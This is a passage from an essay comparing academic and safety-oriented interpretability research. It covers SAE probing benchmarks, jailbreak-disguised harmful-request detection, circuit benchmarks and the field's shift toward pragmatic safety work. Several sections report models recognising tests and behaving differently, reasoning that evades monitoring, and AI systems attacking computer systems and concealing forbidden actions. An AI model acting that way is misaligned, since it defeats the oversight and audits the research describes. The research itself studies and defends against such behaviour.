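A researcher can use whichever method works best on a given task, so SAE probes could be worth having even if they usually do worse than other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how adding SAE probes to the available methods changes the results. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes included and once without. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. With the SAE probe included, it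 is picked for its higher validation score, and the recorded AUROC falls by 0.01.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder:

- With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any size.
- The result was the same when "yes" examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
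- When up to half of the training labels were wrong, the validation labels were unreliable too, so the team compared one SAE probe with logistic regression directly. The SAE probe was no better on average.
- On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, logistic regression generalised better.

The last result is the most damaging, because interpretable features seemed most likely to help with generalisation. Some of the features were irrelevant to the task. For example, one probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for materials in scientific experiments. Removing the features that another language model judged irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 on that task and 0.052 on another.

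All of these probes use only the last token of each text. The team also tried probes that use several tokens, and SAEs looked promising there until the team improved the baselines.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result in an informal post. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise users with harmful intentions. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and made some harmless requests look dangerous, for instance by asking how many words a harmful text contains. They trained the probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

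An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chats closed about half the gap.

The team had expected sparse probes to generalise better, but afterwards wasn't sure whether even an ideal SAE should have won, because the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. The test also left little room for improvement, since the score to beat was 0.999. Smith and colleagues would have found a close second place encouraging, but SAEs didn't achieve that either. This result, along with other negative ones, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

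Marks, who had written *The Geometry of Truth* with Tegmark, objected that the experiment doesn't test SAEs. He argued that it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE might fail. He seems to be right about the sparse probes. But Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction of the activations, which doesn't depend on that hypothesis. Using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar kinds of text and by 0.048 on new ones. The SAE itself was therefore at fault, because it had lost information that the probe needed to generalise.

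### Known and unknown concepts

In all these tests, the researchers decided what to look for before they used the SAE. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that SAEs are poorly suited to this use. An SAE produces concepts as output, so researchers don't have to specify one in advance, as they do with a probe. A medical researcher, for example, could use an SAE to find unexpected properties of patient records that predict an illness. On this view, SAEs can be the better tool for discovery even if they do worse on every test involving known concepts.

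Smith and colleagues' project supports this. When they looked at which SAE features best separated their harmful requests from their harmless ones, one of the best seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main test, so the SAEs helped to prepare the data on which the linear probe outperformed them.

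However, Kantamneni and colleagues also found such flaws without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of texts and reading the ones with the highest scores. Marks gave two more examples of simple methods that did well where SAEs had seemed impressive. In an exercise where researchers audited a model, searching its training data by meaning was a strong baseline. In a task where an SAE had helped remove gender bias from a classifier, deleting gendered words also worked well.

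Marks nevertheless thinks discovery accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He is more interested in problems people know about but can't isolate with data, such as whether a model gives the answer it believes or the one it thinks the user believes. The problem with Alice's opinions in the probing experiments was similar.

The defence is right that tests on known concepts can't settle how useful SAEs are for discovery, but neither can an anecdote about question marks. A fair test would be to hide several odd patterns in a dataset, give one group of researchers an SAE and another a probe and a search engine, and count how many patterns each group finds in the same time. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs miss rare features in artificial data, but SAEs could still do well on this test, because a discovery tool can be useful without finding everything.

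### Circuits and variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate causes inside a model. The team came mostly from universities and included Sarah Wiegreffe, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, AI Safety Support, an OpenAI alignment grant programme and the European Union. The benchmark uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and its tasks include Wang and colleagues' name task, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

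One track of the benchmark is about finding circuits. Each method proposes circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and each circuit gets a faithfulness score:

*f* = (circuit's preference − empty circuit's preference) ÷ (model's preference − empty circuit's preference)

The preference is the right answer's score minus the score of the answer to a contrasting input. Researchers had used this kind of measure to find both parts that help the model and parts that explain it, so Mueller and colleagues split the measure in two. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of *f* over circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between *f* and 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits always have an *f* of 1.5 does better on CPR than one whose circuits always have an *f* of 0.9 (1.5 against 0.9), but worse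 on CMD (0.5 against 0.1).

The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × slope of the output

If an activation changes from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. One calculation gives the estimates for every connection. An estimate is inaccurate if the slope changes between the two values, so the winning version averages the slope over several steps. The method comes from both communities, since Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023 and Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov developed the winning version.

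On the name task in Llama, its circuits had a CMD of 0.01, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. On difficult science questions, their CMD was 0.22. Exact patching, which is much slower, had a CMD of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several connections.

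The other track is about variables in an algorithm. A person adding 17 + 25 carries a one because the units add up to more than nine, but carries nothing when adding 30 + 47. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, replacing the value there with the value from 30 + 47 should change the model's answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search generally did best, as it had in CausalGym, but it trains its directions on the variable being tested. The comparison between SAE features and plain neurons is more informative because both used the same procedure to select which ones to swap. When the variable was the position of the correct choice in a multiple-choice question, swaps in Gemma succeeded 77% of the time with distributed alignment search, 63% with neurons and 51% with SAE features. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE features were generally no better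 than neurons. When the variable was the carried one in an addition problem, every method was at chance on Gemma, which may not carry at all.

BlackboxNLP made the benchmark its shared task for 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers ten methods from four teams. On the name task with GPT-2, combining several circuit methods raised the CPR from 1.85, the score of the earlier overall winner, to 2.43. Another team did well on CMD by dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. The organisers found no clear winner, and many results are missing. For example, the combined method has scores for only three of the eleven pairings of model and task.

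On the variables track, one team improved distributed alignment search by adding non-linear steps. Success on Llama rose from 58% to 70% for the variable representing the country a city is in. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may have the problem Sutter and colleagues had identified, and they call for more controls. CausalGym had provided such controls a year earlier.

### Which rankings have held

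The two circuit scores have since diverged further. By September 2026, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) was first on MIB's official circuit leaderboard. A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared that method's published circuits with its own on twelve model-task pairs. The leaderboard method had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot the model's real preference. On CMD, the newer method averaged about 0.24 and the leaderboard method about 0.92. For a researcher who wants to know how a model works, a lower distance is more useful than a higher leaderboard rank.

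*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also favours neurons. It argues that circuits are already sparse when described in terms of neurons, which weakens one reason for converting activations into SAE features first.

Prompting's lead in steering depends on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a 2026 test in which Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to answer in 32 languages. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines correct language with relevance, the difference of means scored 84.5, prompting about 67 and an SAE method 42.3. The SAE was available at only five layers, which may partly explain its lower score. AxBench also placed the difference of means above SAEs, but it ranked prompting above both.

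Fine-tuning can still beat a simpler intervention. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on the AxBench concepts and a "shift adapter" scored 0.867. These scores aren't comparable with the 2025 figures, because the answers were shorter and the instructions were different.

The evidence that SAEs perform worse than other activation methods is weaker for steering than for probing. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses AxBench's scoring to test methods for controlling how demanding an answer is, across the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. Its sparse method came first on five of the six levels, sometimes narrowly (1.399 against 1.389 on one). The method searches for a good combination of features for each output instead of turning up a single feature.

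*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that SAEs did no better than linear probes on artificial data with new combinations of known features. The best results came from a method that was given the true feature directions and calculated the coefficients separately for each example, as in classical sparse coding. The SAE's faster encoder may therefore be partly responsible for its weaker results.

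Most of these follow-ups use Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1, both from 2024. Prompting worked so much better on the larger Gemma than on the smaller one that its lead may well be wider on today's models, at least for concepts that are easy to put into words.

### Would baselines have shown this sooner?

Researchers could probably have compared SAEs with standard baselines for probing about a year earlier than they did. Linear probes, word counts and differences of means are all older than the SAEs of 2023, and the small models that Cunningham and colleagues used that autumn would have been enough for the comparison. Faruqui and colleagues had already made this kind of comparison with word vectors. Cunningham and colleagues included baselines, but didn't use them on a task for which people already had a good method. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about Kantamneni and colleagues'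 results, notes that few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard baselines, and that most relied on indirect measures.

Researchers could not have tested steering on the scale of AxBench much earlier, because AxBench depended on the labelled features of Gemma Scope, which came out in 2024. That year, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger had already found that SAE features were worse than neurons at separating facts about places.

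Some AI safety researchers also used strong baselines. In the same discussion as Marks, a commenter recalled comparing directions at MATS in 2023. Linear probes had been good at classification but useless for steering, while the difference of means had worked well for both, much as AxBench found two years later. The results appeared only as one figure in the representation engineering paper, and the comparison left out SAEs because they were just being developed.

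## Different aims and what each community overlooks

How much it matters that a method does worse than a baseline depends on what researchers want to use it for. A sparse autoencoder that detects known concepts worse than a linear probe is a poor choice for a safety monitor, but its features might still help a linguist find out which distinctions a model makes. The communities' different purposes explain some of the gaps in what they study.

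### What each community says it is for

Mosbach and colleagues describe the goal of academic work as understanding more deeply how NLP systems behave and how they work internally, without tying that goal to a particular use. Early on, researchers mostly wanted to understand what networks had learned about language, and Potts still mentions the new opportunities that interpretability is creating in linguistics and cognitive science.

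In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) list more purposes, sorted by who would act on the results. Most of the team, which includes Mosbach, Geva, Saphra and Wiegreffe, work at universities. In their examples, a developer removes harmful training data, a doctor checks whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and a regulator wants a summary of whether a system is fair. They also suggest that activation patching may reveal when a model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details.

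Safety researchers tend to have narrower aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants to help things go well with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they don't particularly care whether their work counts as mechanistic interpretability as long as it serves that end. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues, who come from both communities, use a phrase broad enough to cover everyone's aims, "concrete scientific and engineering goals".

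The aims conflict when interpretability makes models better. Orgad's team and Potts both consider it a success that the discovery of induction heads helped engineers improve state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. Some safety researchers would see this as a drawback, because it could speed up the development of systems they consider dangerous. Orgad and colleagues cite people who think safety is the only proper goal and who see performance gains as a "dual use" problem, but they prefer a framework that includes both safety and performance. The disagreement depends on whether faster AI progress is a good thing, which comparing methods cannot settle.

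Funding crosses the boundaries between these communities. Three of the 12 people on Orgad's team have support from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), two of them through a grant for technical AI safety research.

### The turn to practical use

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its findings guide a decision that serves some purpose outside interpretability. They grade it on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies the action, and validation, which is how well that action has been tested. Suppose a team finds the attention heads that tell a model whether a verb's subject is singular or plural. If the team only remarks that this could help fix grammatical errors, the work scores low on both scales. If it specifies which heads to retrain, and on which sentences, the work is concrete but untested. The work scores high on both if the team retrains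 those heads and shows that the model makes fewer errors than after ordinary fine-tuning, without getting worse at anything else.

They consider such cases a small part of the literature. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. This figure is hard to interpret. The share may be higher elsewhere, since the people who submitted had presumably tried to be actionable, but one reviewer was enough to flag a paper.

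Orgad and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. Conferences accept papers for new methods, and reviewers may dismiss applications as "merely engineering". Researchers also compare interpretability methods with each other instead of with prompting or fine-tuning, which the team calls "grading on a curve". The team doesn't expect every study to have an immediate use, and points out that Geva's account of feed-forward layers as a memory later led others to develop methods for editing facts.

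DeepMind's team reached a similar position from the safety side. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and was working on specific safety problems instead. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Without having to work out a circuit, researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda explained in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that they had made the vector from differences between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user".

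The team now starts with a goal, such as making future models believe that nobody is testing them, and looks for a "proxy task" that it can measure today. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. They learned to work this way from their research on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they tried to reproduce activations more accurately at a given level of sparsity, but they couldn't say how small the error had to be, or what a slightly better autoencoder would let anyone do. They learned far more once they tested predictions about how autoencoders could be used, many of which were wrong.

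Nanda and colleagues also recommend "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before designing a new method. This recommendation supports the academic critics who had asked for better baselines in 2023. The team credits thinkers in both academia and the safety community, but the lesson it describes in most detail comes from its own year of work on sparse autoencoders.

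Some safety researchers disliked the change. One commenter argued that asking how research will pay off steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what theirs would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of full understanding with two arguments. First, a model's behaviour can look the same from outside under two different explanations, such as that the model is scheming or that it is not. Second, a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

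The post cites circuits as evidence of progress. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and doesn't cover the feed-forward layers. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, OpenAI found them in models it had trained from scratch to have sparse connections, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary models contain anything as simple. The post also acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

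One reader asked what fully understanding a model could mean, since no person can hold all of its detail in mind. If the goal is only an explanation that is more reliable than the alternatives, the ambitious programme starts to resemble the pragmatic one. Another reader defended the ambitious goal because simple monitors lose their value if training teaches models to hide what the monitors look for. This reader was willing to support projects that might take ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much time people think there is.

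Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

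One tool for such investigations translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

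The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods. Academic NLP's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters a great deal here, because a fluent paragraph about what a model is thinking is easy to believe. Lindsey says monitors based on such tools already run in production but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

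### The case against mechanistic work, and Potts's answer

The most sweeping criticism came from within AI safety. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an article in AI Frontiers, argues that researchers should put much less money and effort into mechanistic work. It recommends instead the approach in *Representation Engineering*, an earlier paper that Dan Hendrycks co-wrote.

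Their theoretical argument is that complex systems are rarely understood through their smallest parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation people can use has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. That would compress the model at least a billionfold, and the paragraph would leave out the rare cases in which models are often most dangerous.

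This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against explanations of a single behaviour. Researchers can describe an induction head in a few sentences and correctly predict what will happen when they disable it, without explaining the billions of other weights.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. Neurons in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another dataset. A study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months, and the components it found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

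The individual examples are fair, but the list also includes saliency maps, which aren't mechanistic in Olah's original sense. The case for switching to representation engineering is weaker still, because its reading vector did slightly worse than sparse autoencoder features at steering in AxBench. That test may have understated its performance, though.

Three months later, Potts answered a wider range of sceptics. He told those who think neural networks are too complex to understand that people designed and built them, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. He answered those who think engineers can do without theory by comparing AI without theory to structural engineering without models of wind. He also listed practical results for those who see none. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing image classifiers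 to find a better classifier. Studying how transformers represent the position of each word also helped engineers build models that can read very long texts.

Potts concedes most on safety, where he had no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes through "free-form analysis", and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody did this by examining the model's circuits or activations.

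There is an inconsistency here. When Potts lists improvements to models, he counts free-form analysis as interpretability work. By that definition, the repair of GPT-4o was a success for interpretability. A narrower definition that excludes free-form analysis would also remove part of his case that interpretability has improved models. The narrower definition is more useful for deciding what to fund, because almost nobody doubts that engineers should analyse their systems in some way.

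The concession is also out of date, since the audit of Sonnet 4.5 later that year is the kind of example Potts lacked. Potts said that someone responsible for a model's safety should rely on large-scale behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. In the Sonnet audit, researchers used interpretability to repair a behavioural test that had stopped working. Potts's advice to move away from AI safety is harder to reconcile with DeepMind's programme, although the field can still broaden its aims if one team narrows its focus.

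### What review articles cover

Review articles give a rough idea of what each community pays attention to. Casper found that, of the 21 subsections in the 2022 survey *Toward Transparent AI*, one was on circuits and four drew largely on work by safety researchers. These low counts are weaker evidence of insularity than they seem. The survey covers deep networks of all kinds, and the safety community was small and new, so a small share is unsurprising. It is also hard to tell from the counts how much of the other 17 subsections a circuit researcher needed to know.

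A page from the safety side, *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, sorts 202 listings into 14 topics for a 2025 review. These are some of the totals:

| Topic | Papers listed | Share of all listings |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 44 | 22% |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 16% |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 15 | 7% |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 | 5% |
| Causal abstraction | 3 | 1.5% |
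| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 1.5% |

The page lists 44 papers on sparse coding and three on the line of work Geiger and Potts had developed at Stanford, which suggests that safety researchers paid little attention to the latter. The counts probably exaggerate this, because the reverse engineering category also includes work that tests the causal effects of a model's parts. The page includes a warning that its categories aren't very clean. Sparse coding was the largest topic in the year when DeepMind's team made it a lower priority, although some of the 44 papers may be critical of it. None of the 14 headings is about languages other than English or studies with users.

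*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 survey, shows how far the literatures have merged. Its 27 authors include Elazar, Saphra and Geva as well as researchers from safety organisations. Its history of the field goes back to a 1969 study by Minsky and Papert of what particular neural networks could represent, and it covers NLP's checks on probes and older alternatives to sparse autoencoders. But it has no section devoted to linguistic theory, other languages or studies with users. That is reasonable for a survey about safety, and those subjects may come up under other headings. If the whole field develops in the same way, however, it will keep more of academic NLP's methods than of its research questions.

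### Neglect, division of labour and access

Safety researchers make little use of linguistic theory, which is mostly sensible specialisation. They can usually study whether a model is hiding something without, for example, a theory of relative clauses. Some are interested in how models relate to human cognition, and the 2025 review lists six papers that compare AI systems with human brains and learning. But linguists' work on the difference between what a sentence literally means and what it implies seems directly relevant to deception, since Berger found that models can mislead people without stating anything false. Linguists have studied this difference since the philosopher Paul Grice wrote about it in the 1970s, and people who build lie detectors could use their work to decide what a detector should look for besides false statements.

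The neglect of languages other than English is harder to excuse. Most of the best-known experiments, from ELMo to Gemma, use English text, even though many open models can handle dozens of languages. Both communities have produced exceptions. Tsinghua researchers were studying translation networks in 2017, and Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama in 32 languages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The gap matters for linguistics and also for safety, since a safety monitor trained only on English requests may miss the same requests in Hausa.

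Both communities also do too few studies with the people who are supposed to benefit. Academics often justify explanations by their value to users, but Orgad and colleagues point to evidence that explanations don't reliably help people do tasks better, and call for more experiments. The word intrusion tests used human judges, but only to check whether people could make sense of a dimension. In a better example, Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and showed that people could learn them.

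For safety researchers, the user is more likely to be an auditor. In a 2025 exercise described in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new papers, teams looked for a goal that a model had learned to hide. The team that could only chat with the model failed. The other teams could search the training data as well as examine the model's internals, so the exercise is useful evidence about access but doesn't isolate the value of interpretability. Studies with people are rare because they are slow and expensive, but both communities have the means to do them.

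Lack of access is a much better reason for working on small models. Most methods need a model's weights and activations, and companies keep those of their strongest models secret. Orgad and colleagues see a tension here, since concern about these same models is a common reason for doing interpretability research. People outside the companies lack this access whichever community they belong to, so an independent safety researcher is in much the same position as a PhD student in NLP. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could study Claude Opus 4.6 before its release because they worked at Anthropic, though they have also released their code and versions of their tool for open models.

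Secrecy only partly explains why researchers outside these companies study small models, because they can download far larger ones than the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models in AxBench. The cost of computing is probably the main obstacle. Some researchers choose small models deliberately, as the OpenAI team did when it looked for circuits simple enough to understand in full.

Academic researchers were not far behind in studying deception. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell published a paper in the Findings of EMNLP on detecting lies from a model's internal state, and Ravfogel and colleagues later studied how truth directions develop. Nanda points out that models have only recently become capable enough for researchers to study behaviour such as recognising a test, so the lack of earlier experiments isn't evidence of neglect.

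Casper went further and argued that detecting deception is technically almost the same as detecting trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. If so, older research on trojans had already addressed much of the problem. A commenter objected that a deceptive model doesn't necessarily behave very differently when it deceives. Later evidence supports the commenter. Probes detected models with hidden triggers almost perfectly, but many failed on models that played characters with false beliefs.

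Both communities say they have neglected older baselines, and the simplest baseline may be the single neuron. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argues in an informal 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. The network's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons become easy to interpret.

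Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as easy to interpret. The hypothesis fits the results of the MIB benchmark, where sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. NLP researchers were studying single neurons in language models by 2015, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2019 method for finding the relevant ones automatically. If Cammarata is right, safety researchers moved on from neurons too soon.

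Western researchers in both communities use Chinese work when it provides a tool, such as *Llama Scope*, or a famous result, such as knowledge neurons. But two of the papers that try to set the field's direction, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (12 authors) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (27 authors), list no affiliations in China. People often choose co-authors they already know, which may be enough to explain this. Language and access are unlikely explanations, since groups such as OpenMOSS publish in English and release their software.
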